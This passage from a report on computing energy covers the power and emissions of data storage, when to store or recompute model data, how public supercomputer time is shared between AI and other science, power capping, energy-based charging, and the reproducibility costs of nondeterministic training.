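| With erasure coding at 1.4 times the original size | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| With three full copies instead | 2.2 | 7.9 |

A petabyte on disk with erasure coding therefore needs about 1.04 kilowatts:

1.04 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 9.1 megawatt-hours a year

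That is about what a server with eight H100s uses in six weeks of training. Storing the same data on flash uses 32 megawatt-hours. Keeping three full copies uses 19 megawatt-hours on disk and 69 on flash.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They would be higher if the disks were smaller or partly empty, and cloud companies buy capacity before they need it. Berthelot and Schien found few, if any, estimates that cover all the equipment involved in storing data. They also found that studies reach different conclusions about whether disks or flash do less environmental damage. The two works they cite in favour of flash are an assessment of a product from Pure Storage, which sells flash systems, and a post on that company's blog.

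### What AI projects keep

A text project needs little storage. The cleaned text for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from earlier sections takes up 23 terabytes. The table below assumes that the raw text is ten times as large and that the developers keep all 720 hourly checkpoints. It also includes logs of 17 trillion tokens of use, by which point inference has taken as much compute as the final training run. The images and video are separate examples with assumed file sizes. All the energy figures are for disk with erasure coding.

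| Stored data | Size, in terabytes | Energy per year, in megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| Cleaned text, 5.8 trillion tokens | 23 | 0.2 |
| Logs of 17 trillion tokens | 68 | 0.6 |
| Raw text | 230 | 2.1 |
| All hourly checkpoints | 300 | 2.7 |
| One billion images of 200 kilobytes | 200 | 1.8 |
| Ten million hours of video at 5 megabits per second | 22,500 | 205 |

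The text project stores about 620 terabytes in all, which uses 5.6 megawatt-hours a year. Its final training run used about 840 megawatt-hours, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, so a year of storage adds less than 1% to the energy used by the run. Storing the video collection for a year would use a quarter as much energy as that training run. If the developers also kept three processed versions of similar size, storing all four for a year would use about as much energy as the run.

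The checkpoint sizes are based on 14 bytes per parameter. This matches an example in the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which gives 980 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Training clusters often use flash storage so that their chips don't sit idle while data loads. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a cluster that started with almost 3 petabytes of flash. It held training-ready text, checkpoints and other output from the runs. IBM collected and cleaned the text in the cloud. At 1.9 watts per terabyte, the flash would draw about 5.5 kilowatts, less than a single server with eight H100s draws during training.

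Meta built a much larger system for its Llama 3 models, with 240 petabytes of storage on 7,500 flash servers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Even 20 trillion tokens of text would fill only 1/3,000 of that storage.

The storage system was probably sized more for speed than for capacity. It could transfer 2 terabytes per second continuously and 7 at its peak, and saving checkpoints still used all of its bandwidth for short periods. A checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would be about 5.7 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, and writing it would take about three seconds at the continuous rate. If all 16,000 chips had to wait, each checkpoint would use up 13 chip-hours.

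The power draw of Meta's storage system is uncertain because each server held only 32 terabytes, far less than Azure's flash enclosures. At Azure's 1.9 watts per terabyte, the system would draw about 0.45 megawatts. If each server drew 600 watts, Lawrence Berkeley's figure for a two-processor server at full load, the system would draw 4.5 megawatts. The training servers for 16,000 H100s would draw about 15.6 megawatts, at the 7.8 kilowatts per server that Newkirk and colleagues measured. Storage could therefore have added 3% to 29% to the power drawn by the training servers.

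### When preparing data rivals training

Recommender systems are the best-documented case in which storing and preparing data can together use more power than the training chips. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal et al., 2021) reports this result from a study of three of the most widely used recommender models at Meta, where most of the researchers worked. Because each data centre has a fixed power budget, the power used for storage and preparation directly limited how many training chips Meta could run.

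Each training example records that a service showed someone an item and whether the person responded. It contains thousands of "features", such as the pages that the person has liked. The three models' compressed datasets took up 2.9, 13.5 and 29.2 petabytes. Before training on an example, computers must fetch it, decrypt and decompress it, discard the features that the model doesn't use, and convert the rest into suitable numbers. Meta repeats this work for every training job.

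The researchers first tried preparing the data on the training server's own processors, but the AI chips then spent 56% of their time waiting for data. Meta therefore moved the work to separate servers. Each eight-chip training server needed between 9 and 55 of these data-preparation servers, depending on the model.

A rough calculation, which leaves out the disks, supports the finding about power. Lawrence Berkeley puts the maximum power of an older single-processor server at 118 watts. At that rate, the 24 servers needed to prepare data for one of the models would draw 2.8 kilowatts, compared with 2.4 for eight V100 chips like those in the researchers' test server. The 55 servers needed for another model would draw 6.5 kilowatts, and the nine needed for a third would draw 1.1.

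Meta also had to buy far more disk space than its data needed, because a disk has to move its reading head into position for each request and so can serve only a limited number per second. Disks with just enough room for three copies of the data would have been more than eight times too slow. Closing that gap with disks alone would have taken 24 petabytes of disk for each petabyte of data. At 0.74 watts per terabyte, that would use 156 megawatt-hours a year, compared with 6.5 for a single copy.

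Flash would solve the speed problem but create a capacity problem. Meta's flash servers handled 3.3 times as many requests per watt as its disk servers, but stored only 9% as much data per watt. This helps explain why studies disagree about which is more efficient, because the answer depends on whether efficiency is measured by data stored or requests served. Using both could work better than using either alone. Between 18% and 39% of each model's stored data supplied 80% of what the training jobs read, so an operator could keep that part on flash and the rest on disk.

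Better software reduced the power for storage and preparation by a factor of 2.59. The engineers first stored each feature separately, so that jobs could read only the ones they needed. This doubled the speed of preparation, but it replaced long reads of about 8 megabytes with short ones of about 20 kilobytes, and the disks' throughput fell by 97%. The engineers recovered it by fetching neighbouring features together, placing popular features next to each other and writing data in larger blocks. After all the changes, the disks delivered data 2.41 times as fast as they had originally, and the preparation servers worked 2.94 times as fast.

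These findings do not apply to language models, which do far more calculation on each byte of data. The cluster training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model reads 23 terabytes of text in 30 days, or 9 megabytes per second, which is about 70 kilobytes per second for each server. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, a training server took in between 4.7 and 16.5 gigabytes per second, at least 65,000 times as much. Developers of language models also clean and split their text once and reuse it. Training on video probably falls in between, because the files are large and need decoding.

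### When to keep data and when to recompute it

Anyone with data that a computer can produce again has to choose between storing it and recomputing it when necessary. If the aim is to save energy, it is worth keeping the data as long as

storage power × time < expected number of uses × energy to recompute once

The left side is the energy spent on storage, and the right side is the energy that storage is expected to save. The expected saving can be less than the energy of one recomputation, since there may be only a 10% chance that anyone will need the data again. If exactly one use is certain, the break-even time is the recomputation energy divided by the storage power. Data used repeatedly is worth keeping if the average interval between uses is shorter than that time. The rule leaves out the energy needed to write and read the data, and including it would make storage slightly less attractive.

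The largest Noor model, described earlier, has 13 billion parameters and therefore takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training it used an estimated 22.9 megawatt-hours. On disk with erasure coding, storing it takes

0.026 terabytes × 1.04 watts per terabyte ≈ 0.027 watts, or 0.24 kilowatt-hours a year

22,900 kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.24 kilowatt-hours a year ≈ 97,000 years

Even with three full copies, the break-even time would be about 45,000 years, so the details hardly matter. Keeping the model for ten years is worth the energy if the chance that someone would otherwise have to retrain it is more than about one in 10,000.

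The result is very different for activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes on to the next as it processes text. Researchers who study a model's internal workings sometimes store them, so that they don't have to run the model again for each analysis. Suppose that a 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, each producing 5,120 numbers per token at two bytes per number, which are typical dimensions for its size:

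40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 410,000 bytes per token

The text itself takes about four bytes per token, so the activations take up 100,000 times as much space. Recomputing them requires only a forward pass, at two FLOP per parameter, or 26 billion FLOP per token. Noor's chips performed 100 trillion FLOP per second. Each used 705 watts, including its share of the ordinary processors and the building's overhead, so recomputing the activations for one token takes about 0.18 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). Therefore:

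storage power = 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ terabytes × 1.04 watts per terabyte ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ watts

break-even time = 0.18 joules ÷ 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ watts ≈ 430,000 seconds, or five days

The activations for 10 billion tokens would fill 4.1 petabytes, and storing them would take 37 megawatt-hours a year. Recomputing them all once would take about half a megawatt-hour.

Newer chips shorten the break-even time because they use less energy per FLOP. With H100s at 40% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the break-even time falls to about two days. Storing the activations without erasure coding lengthens it from five days to seven on the older chips. Omitting erasure coding makes sense here because the owner can recompute anything that is lost.

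Saving fewer layers has a bigger effect on the break-even time. If researchers need only three of the 40 layers, and one of them is near the end of the model, recomputation takes almost as much energy as before but storage needs only 3/40 of the space. That raises the break-even time from five days to more than two months.

*TIDE* (2026) describes a system that stores activations in this selective way. It saves the activations from three layers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and uses them to train a small helper model that speeds up the large one. Each layer produces 2,880 numbers per token, so the three layers take up 17,280 bytes per token. One copy of the large model, running on four chips, generates 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per second, which produces 9 to 10 terabytes of activations a day. Storing a full year's output would take over 3 petabytes, but there is little reason to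 keep the data for long because the system trains the helper model while the large one serves users.

The value of some data, such as checkpoints, drops suddenly. An hour of training the 30-billion-parameter model uses about 1.2 megawatt-hours, including the building's overhead. Storing its latest checkpoint on flash with erasure coding for that hour takes about 1.6 watt-hours, so storing it is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is more than about one in 750,000. Once the next checkpoint is safely on the drives, the old one is useful only if the new one is faulty or someone wants to study how the model changed during training.

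Meta also has to choose whether to store or recompute prepared data for its recommender systems. It currently prepares the data again for each job, though Zhao and colleagues were exploring whether to store the results. Storing prepared data would save the most for features that many jobs use in the same form, while features that engineers are still changing are better recomputed.

The rule doesn't cover data that nobody can produce again, such as web pages that have since disappeared or records of how people used a service. Whether to keep such data depends on how valuable it might be and whether the owner is allowed to keep it. Zhao and colleagues write that Meta strongly favors keeping features, even when this takes more storage, because its engineers need them for experiments.

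The rule also overstates what an owner saves by deleting a few files. A disk with some free space spins as fast as a full one, so deleting a file saves almost no energy unless the operator can switch off a drive or buy fewer new ones. Berthelot and Schien similarly argue that campaigns asking people to send fewer emails have an uncertain environmental benefit. A saving is more realistic for the 4.1 petabytes of activations, which would fill well over a hundred of the largest disks of 2024.

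The data's owner may be short of machine time rather than energy. Recomputing activations for 10 billion tokens would take about 720 chip-hours on Noor's hardware. A researcher with a fixed allocation of machine time might prefer to store them for months if there is enough disk space and someone else pays for the electricity. This would use more energy but leave more of the allocation for other experiments.

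### Emissions from manufacturing

Manufacturing accounts for a much larger share of storage's climate impact than of computing's. At Azure, storage causes 33% of the emissions from running the general-purpose cloud but 61% of the emissions from making its equipment. Both figures count the drives inside servers as storage.

Tannu and Nair estimate in *The Dirty Secret of SSDs* that manufacturing flash emits 0.16 kilograms of CO₂ per gigabyte, or 160 kilograms per terabyte. Flash drives account for 80% of the manufacturing emissions of Azure's flash racks, so manufacturing a whole rack would emit about 200 kilograms per terabyte. Manufacturing Azure's disk racks emits about a tenth as much, or about 20 kilograms per terabyte. The table spreads these emissions over five years and adds emissions from electricity use, based on Lawrence Berkeley's average of 0.34 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour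 for American data centres.

| Kilograms of CO₂ per terabyte per year | Disk | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including building overhead | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Manufacturing, spread over five years | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 6.2 | 48 |

Including manufacturing thus nearly triples the emissions of disk storage and increases those of flash about sixfold. Both factors are rough. Published estimates for flash vary so much that, according to McAllister and colleagues, making one A100 chip could emit as much as making a flash drive of anywhere from 1.6 to 17 terabytes.

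Annual manufacturing emissions also depend on how long a drive is assumed to last. Each flash cell survives a limited number of writes, so a drive that stores frequent checkpoints may wear out much sooner than one that holds a fixed collection of text. *The case for accurate lifetime accounting in carbon metrics* identifies the lifetime of flash drives as especially hard to measure. Operators can reduce annual manufacturing emissions by keeping drives longer, but each added year saves less. Extending a drive's life from three years to six halves the annual figure, and halving it again would require extending it to twelve. Older disks also fail more often, so operators may need to store more spare blocks.

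If the keep-or-recompute rule counts emissions instead of energy, it must also include emissions from manufacturing AI chips. Manufacturing the chips adds much less, about 10% of their lifetime emissions in the estimate for Google's chips that Newkirk and colleagues cite. With both adjustments, and the same electricity supply for storage and computing, the break-even time for the Noor model falls from 97,000 years to about 38,000. For the activations of all 40 layers, it falls from five days to two on disk, and to about six hours on flash.

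## Sharing a public supercomputer between AI and other science

Public supercomputing centres have to share out time on a machine of fixed size, and there is far more work than it can do. At some centres, AI now takes more than half of the computing and competes with climate models, materials simulations and other science. Centres can save energy in several ways, but only some of these ways leave more machine time for other users.

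### Calls, quotas and the power supply

Scientists usually get time on a public supercomputer by answering a call for proposals. INCITE, a programme of the US Department of Energy, gives out 60% of the available time on the leading supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. For 2026, according to INCITE (2025), researchers submitted 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours. Panels of scientists from each discipline assessed them over four months, staff at the centres checked that the software was ready to run, and 75 projects received time. A second programme awarded 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (U.S. Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025).

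The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them, has separate routes for AI. According to Wood, in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, review takes four months for a large conventional project and six for an extremely large one. A scientific AI project waits one month and gets a fixed amount of time, first come, first served. A company can get 5,000 hours on a GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) within two working days, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days. The division between AI and other science depends partly on how much time EuroHPC sets aside for each, and it limits some routes to 25% or 30% of the EU's time.

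Allocations often include a storage quota. In 2024, the Swiss research institute PSI had a yearly share of 400,000 node-hours and 65 terabytes at the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The cleaned text for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would fit in that space, but its 300 terabytes of hourly checkpoints would not. Such quotas limit disk space much more than electricity. At ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer, the file systems draw about 40 of the machine's 3,500 kilowatts, according to *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (Jackson, Simpson and Turner, 2023).

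The power supply limits the whole machine, whoever is using it. An ARCHER2 server draws about 510 watts when busy and 230 when idle, so idle servers waste a lot of electricity. The centre keeps more than 90% of them busy.

### AI's share of the hours

The highest published share comes from France, where AI accounted for 76% of the GPU hours that researchers used at the three national centres in 2025. The figure is from a foreword in the *Annual Report* of GENCI, the public company that provides the country's supercomputers. AI's share of all the computing is probably lower, because the 76% leaves out work on ordinary processors, for which researchers requested 4.6 billion core-hours (a core is one of the many calculating units in a processor). Requests for time on Jean Zay, the machine most popular with AI researchers, approached five times its capacity.

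Eleven European countries jointly run LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. In June 2025, its operators reported that over half of its computing resources had gone to "AI-related research and innovation", a phrase they did not define (LUMI, 2025). In a later survey of LUMI users, people working on AI outnumbered physicists for the first time.

The term "AI-related" can cover very different work. Another foreword in GENCI's report says that in 2025, for the first time, GENCI allocated more hours to "AI for Science" than to traditional AI. A team that trains a neural network to forecast the weather could count as AI in one country's statistics and as earth science in another's.

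The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* divides 7.6 million node-hours in the centre's main programme for scientists by research field. Physics used 35%, chemistry and materials 29%, and computer science only 2%. Swiss researchers also trained the Apertus models on the centre's machine, Alps, but the table has no line for the Swiss AI Initiative, the national project behind those models. It also doesn't show how much AI the physicists and chemists used.

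The Swiss AI Initiative began with more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, and EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that a third call for large projects allocated another 8.5 million. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model occupied about 40% of the machine's GH200 chips, according to a session description from the supercomputing conference ISC. Alps has nearly 11,000 of these chips, which could supply about 96 million chip-hours a year. Apertus 70B used 6 million chip-hours, or about 6% of that, so an AI project can occupy much of a machine for weeks and still use a small share of its annual capacity.

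American awards are equally hard to classify. INCITE (2026) lists each project's scientific discipline and its node-hours on each machine, but not the type of computing. Five of the ten awards that INCITE highlighted for 2026 involve AI. One provides 1.25 million node-hours for "AI-facilitated" predictions of the plasma in fusion reactors, but much of that time could go to conventional simulations that produce training data. The highlighted awards are also not a representative sample.

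EuroHPC JU (2025) reports more than 145 million node-hours for 2,334 projects over five years but doesn't give AI's share. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 GH200 chips, is a machine for AI research, so most of its hours should count as AI, but there appears to be no public breakdown.

The public share of AI supercomputing has shrunk, even as AI has taken up a larger share of public machines. Epoch AI's 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers found that companies' share of their combined performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the percentages are approximate. The public share has probably fallen further since, because the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. Alps, one of the largest public machines, has about 0.05% of that stock. The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with more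 than 100,000 AI processors each, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), but each would have equalled only about 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

### A climate model and a language model compared

Climate research is one of the main uses of public supercomputers. Palomas, Utrera and colleagues (August 2026) examined its energy use in *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects*. They looked first at CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which research centres run the same experiments on their own climate models and compare the results. More than 40 centres took part in the round, which ended in 2021.

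The CMIP6 estimate multiplies the energy each centre used for its published simulations by the building's PUE and by its supplier's emissions per kilowatt-hour. This gives a total of 1,692 tonnes of CO₂ for the eight centres with complete data. The true total for CMIP6 must be higher, because most centres are missing and one British institution counted its emissions as zero because it buys electricity on a green tariff. The method also leaves out test runs and discarded simulations, so the estimate is closer to one for an AI developer's final runs than to one for a whole AI project. In the next round, CMIP7, centres are asked to report tests and discarded runs too.

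Palomas and colleagues then used power readings from a newer and much more detailed model, which divides the Earth's surface into cells 5 kilometres across. On MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, it needs 475 servers for a day to simulate one year of climate. The servers averaged 900 watts each across more than 2,000 runs:

475 servers × 24 hours = 11,400 node-hours

11,400 node-hours × 0.9 kilowatts ≈ 10.3 megawatt-hours per simulated year

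Including the building's overhead, at a PUE of 1.08, raises the 10.3 megawatt-hours to 11.1. Subtracting the 390 watts that each server draws when idle would reduce the 10.3 to 5.8. CMIP7's guidelines favour subtracting idle power because this isolates the effect of the software. Palomas and colleagues recommend the full figure as the standard because it reflects the electricity the centre has to supply.

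The table compares a century of this simulation with the pretraining of Apertus 70B, assuming four chips in each Alps server. Neither column includes the building's overhead.

| | 100 simulated years | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Node-hours | 1.14 million | 1.5 million |
| Energy per node-hour, in kilowatt-hours | 0.9 | 2.24 |
| Total energy, in megawatt-hours | about 1,030 | about 3,400 |

The language model needed as many node-hours as 132 simulated years of climate, and as much energy as 330. The energy figure for Apertus assumes 560 watts per chip, while the climate figure comes from readings of whole servers, so the real gap may be wider. AI projects don't necessarily use more energy than climate projects. Climate scientists run many versions of each simulation to estimate uncertainty, just as AI developers run many experiments, and coarser climate models need far less computing per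 simulated year.

### Fitting more work under a power limit

An operator can reduce the power that processors draw by lowering their clock speed, the number of steps they take per second, or by capping each chip's power in watts. A chip near its cap lowers its own clock speed, according to *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025).

A program that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory barely slows down, while one that calculates constantly slows almost in proportion.

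Lower speeds save energy because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, so power rises more steeply than speed. In a common approximation, the part of a server's power that depends on its work rises with the cube of the clock speed. For an ARCHER2 server, that part is 510 − 230 = 280 watts. The energy for a job that takes an hour at full speed would be:

full speed: (230 + 280) watts × 1 hour = 510 watt-hours

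80% speed: (230 + 280 × 0.8³) watts × 1.25 hours ≈ 467 watt-hours

50% speed: (230 + 280 × 0.5³) watts × 2 hours = 530 watt-hours

At half speed the job uses more energy than at full speed, because the server's idle power runs for twice as long.

**Clock speed at ARCHER2.** The centre lowered its default clock speed in late 2022, when Britain feared power shortages. The old setting was nominally 2.25 gigahertz, but the processors typically boosted themselves to about 2.8. The new one held them at 2.0. Average power for the computing cabinets fell from 3,010 to 2,530 kilowatts, or 16%. Jackson and colleagues also tested individual programs, including these four:

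| Program | Energy saved | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| VASP (materials) | 12% | 5% |
| ONETEP (materials) | 18% | 9% |
| Nektar++ (fluid flow) | 20% | 25% |
| LAMMPS (molecules) | 8% | 35% |

Programs expected to slow by more than 10% kept the old setting, and users could override the default for any job. An earlier change to the processors' settings had saved 210 kilowatts and slowed the test programs by at most 1%.

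In *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024), Zhao, Samsi and colleagues tested power caps at MIT on Nvidia V100 chips, which have a maximum of 250 watts. A 200-watt cap reduced the energy needed to train the language model BERT by about 15%, an image classifier by about 10%, and a model of molecules by 15% to 20%. Training slowed by less than 5% for all three, and hardly at all for BERT. A 100-watt cap saved 40% to 60% of the energy but reduced speed by 30% to 40%, so training took roughly one and a half times as long.

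The effect across the centre's ordinary jobs was smaller. Among 123,204 jobs, the capped ones drew about 10 watts less per chip on average, or about 5 watts less after the researchers matched them with similar uncapped jobs. The average job drew only 70 watts, so most jobs probably never came near the cap. *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025) reports the same pattern for molecular simulations on A100 chips, which often stayed below their maximum power.

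A power cap lets a centre do more work only if it has more chips to run. One megawatt supplies 4,000 chips at 250 watts each, or 5,000 capped at 200 watts. If each capped chip keeps 95% of its speed, the 5,000 do 19% more work than the 4,000, ignoring the power used by the rest of the servers. A centre with only 4,000 chips does 5% less work under the cap.

Extra hardware has its own environmental impact. *Economical and ecological impact of sector coupling applied to computing clusters* (2026) cites a test in which a lower clock speed reduced power by about 40% and performance by 19%. Restoring the lost output would take 23% more processors. In a scenario with a medium workload, the emissions from making them outweighed the emissions saved by using less power. In another scenario, where waiting jobs filled the gaps in the schedule, total emissions still fell by almost 20%.

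Lower-precision arithmetic can increase output without more chips. LUMI performs 0.38 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. It reaches 2.35 × 10¹⁸, about six times as much, on a related test that does most of the calculation with fewer digits and then refines the answer. AI training already uses low precision, but many simulations can't switch so easily because small rounding errors may build up over millions of steps.

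Scheduling software helps by starting small jobs in the gaps between large ones. It can also make use of the difference between rated and actual power. With 10 megawatts for computing, a centre could run 980 eight-chip H100 servers at their rated 10.2 kilowatts, but about 1,280 at the 7.8 kilowatts that Newkirk and colleagues measured in demanding training. Running the larger number would require power caps, or a scheduler that delays jobs, in case too many servers peak together.

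Some centres also try to run jobs when clean electricity is plentiful. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (Eich, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster in Aachen where users can choose such hours and receive weekly reports on their energy use. This can work on a cluster with idle periods, but Palomas and colleagues point out that on a full supercomputer another job takes the delayed job's place.

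### Charging for energy instead of hours

Users have little reason to save energy when their budget is in node-hours. Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues surveyed more than 300 supercomputer users for *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025). Of those who answered the relevant questions, 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used, but only 27% knew how much energy those jobs used. When choosing a machine, 46% considered performance very important, and 12% considered energy efficiency very important.

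A centre could give each project a budget in kilowatt-hours instead. But charging only for energy would make it cheap to reserve a server and leave it mostly idle, although nobody else could use it in the meantime. Kamatar and colleagues therefore propose averaging the energy a job uses with the energy it could have used:

charge = (energy used + running time × maximum power) ÷ 2

Suppose a server can draw at most 1 kilowatt. A climate simulation that often waits for data from memory runs on it for 10 hours at 400 watts, and an AI training job runs on it for 8 hours at 900 watts.

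| Basis of the charge | Climate simulation | AI training | Cheaper job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-hours | 10 | 8 | AI training |
| Energy used, in kilowatt-hours | 4.0 | 7.2 | Climate simulation |
| Average of actual and possible energy | 7.0 | 7.6 | Climate simulation |

The same reversal can happen when a user chooses between machines. Kamatar and colleagues solved a large matrix problem on an older P100 chip and a newer A100. The A100 took 39% less time but used 2.4 times as much energy. The charge for using the A100 would be lower if billed by the hour, but was about 50% higher under their formula. The result applies to this problem, which could not make full use of the newer chip, and not to AI training in general.

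The researchers also simulated 142,380 jobs on four machines. Users who always picked the machine with the lowest new charge consumed 328 megawatt-hours, compared with 486 for users who picked whichever machine would finish first. Users who accepted a higher charge only if another machine would at least halve the time consumed 407 megawatt-hours, and completed the first 100,000 jobs as quickly as users who always picked the earliest finish.

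To see how people would behave, Kamatar and colleagues had 90 participants play a scheduling game with limited time and a limited budget.

| Version of the game | Energy used, in kilowatt-hours | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge by time | 3,262 | 14.5 |
| Charge by time, with energy use displayed | 3,142 | 14.9 |
| Charge by the energy formula | 1,928 | 9.7 |

Displaying the energy made no significant difference. Charging for it reduced consumption by 41%, but much of that reduction came from players doing less work. Energy per completed job fell from 225 to 199 kilowatt-hours, or 12%. The researchers could not make the budgets in the different versions exactly equal, which may explain why players completed fewer jobs. Energy use was also lower among players who completed the same number of jobs, mainly because they chose more efficient machines. We cannot tell from a game whether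 scientists with a deadline would do the same.

Users at a centre with only one kind of machine would have to save energy in other ways, such as lowering the clock speed. *Pricing Schemes for Energy-Efficient HPC Systems* (2018), which compared four pricing schemes in a simulation, recommends passing the energy cost on to users and giving them tools to measure and adjust it. However, Pasianotto and colleagues describe working out each job's share of the energy used by shared file systems as an unsolved problem.

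### Savings and the rebound effect

Greater efficiency may not reduce energy use, because people tend to use more of something when it becomes cheaper. This "rebound" can cancel part or all of the saving. Zhao, Samsi and colleagues warn that users who notice their jobs running slower under a power cap may submit more jobs, which could cancel the saving or even increase total consumption.

The long queues at public centres make a rebound likely. A recent Finnish call for time on LUMI drew requests for three times the GPU capacity on offer. If better software reduced a training project's needs from 90,000 to 72,000 node-hours, other projects would quickly take the 18,000 freed, and the centre's electricity use would hardly change. For someone who allocates computing time, this would be a success, because the same machine and electricity would produce more science, but it would be a failure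 if the aim was to use less electricity.

The main reply to the rebound argument is that a centre's power supply limits its total energy use. New demand can use up a saving, but at 3.5 megawatts ARCHER2 cannot use more than about 31 gigawatt-hours a year, however many jobs its users submit.

ARCHER2's lower clock speed also shows that a saving can last. Its servers were already almost all busy, so users had no spare ones on which to run extra jobs. The reduction of 480 kilowatts amounts to about 4.2 gigawatt-hours over a year. But the affected jobs took longer and so used more machine time. The centre could have used the saved electricity for more computing only by buying more servers.

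The money saved by using less energy may not buy much. Jackson and colleagues write that in many countries, a large supercomputer's lifetime electricity costs now match or exceed its purchase price. But at CSCS, energy made up 16% of spending in 2025, so using 10% less would have saved only 1.6% of the total.

A fixed supply caps consumption only until the centre expands or replaces its machine. Palomas and colleagues calculate that between 2011 and 2025 leading supercomputers became 18 times as energy-efficient on average, but also 64 times as fast, so their power draw rose up to fourfold. Efficiency alone did not hold power use down, even in publicly funded computing. It may not have caused the growth, however, since governments also wanted faster machines for other reasons.

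## Does saving energy make results harder to reproduce?

Saving energy can make results harder to reproduce when checking them means repeating whole training runs. These repeats can multiply the energy an experiment needs, so a laboratory with a tighter energy budget will do fewer of them. Other checks need only a small fraction of a run, and publishing a model can save energy because other researchers don't have to train it again.

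*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (Woods, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "reproducing" a result. Repeatability means getting the identical result again from the same code, data and settings. Reproducibility means reaching the same conclusion again when incidental conditions differ, such as the chips or the random numbers.

A result can be repeatable on one system without being reproducible on another. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) describes tests of whether the order of the training data affects small language models. The order seemed to make a large difference on Nvidia's software platform, but the effect disappeared on MLX, Apple's software for machine learning. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is a quirk in how Nvidia's platform optimised the program. Someone who repeated the experiment exactly would probably have found the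 same effect and missed the mistake.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

Training involves many random choices, including the initial values of the parameters and the order of the data. Developers can fix these choices by setting a seed, a number from which the program generates all its random numbers. Runs often still aren't repeatable, because the result also depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers.

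Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, and round off the rest. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

The first sum in brackets would need 15 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10⁸ and loses the small number. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the small number remains.

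An AI chip does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary. Qiang and colleagues describe how this happens in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text. To work out how the parameters should change, hundreds of units on the chip each calculate part of the same sum and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. Tiny differences in timing change the order of these additions, which changes how the total is rounded.

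The effect on one operation is small. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one test and notes that no seed can control it. But each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences persist and can grow. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 short training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of parameters.

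The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, in which Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers repeatedly, controlling the seeds and the chip's rounding separately. Accuracy barely changed between runs. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, its standard deviation was at most 0.1 percentage points. But two trained copies disagreed on 14.7% of the test images when only the rounding varied, and on 14.9% when only the seeds varied.

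Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones. They concluded that the chip accounted for nearly 74% of the variation. But if the sources of variation are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up and their standard deviations don't. On that basis, the chip's share was 0.02² ÷ 0.027², or about 55%. Rounding therefore seems to matter about as much as the random choices do, at least for this classifier.

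### What repeatable training costs

The obvious way to make a sum repeatable is to fix the order of the additions, but units that finish early must then wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the speed of the backward step of FlashAttention-3, a popular program for calculating attention, by up to 37.9%. The step therefore took up to 61% more time (1 ÷ (1 − 0.379) = 1.61).

A whole training run slows down less, because making the other large calculations in language-model training repeatable adds little time. If the backward attention step normally takes a fifth of the time, a 61% increase in that step makes the run about 12% longer. Qiang and colleagues also reduced the waiting by reordering the units' work, which made whole blocks of a language model 2% to 10% faster than with the earlier repeatable method.

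*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need to wait by rounding each unit's contribution to a whole number of very small, equal steps before adding it. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding if the total fits in the available space, so the units can add their contributions in any order and get the same total. The program calculates a limit on the total in advance and chooses the step size so that the total always fits.

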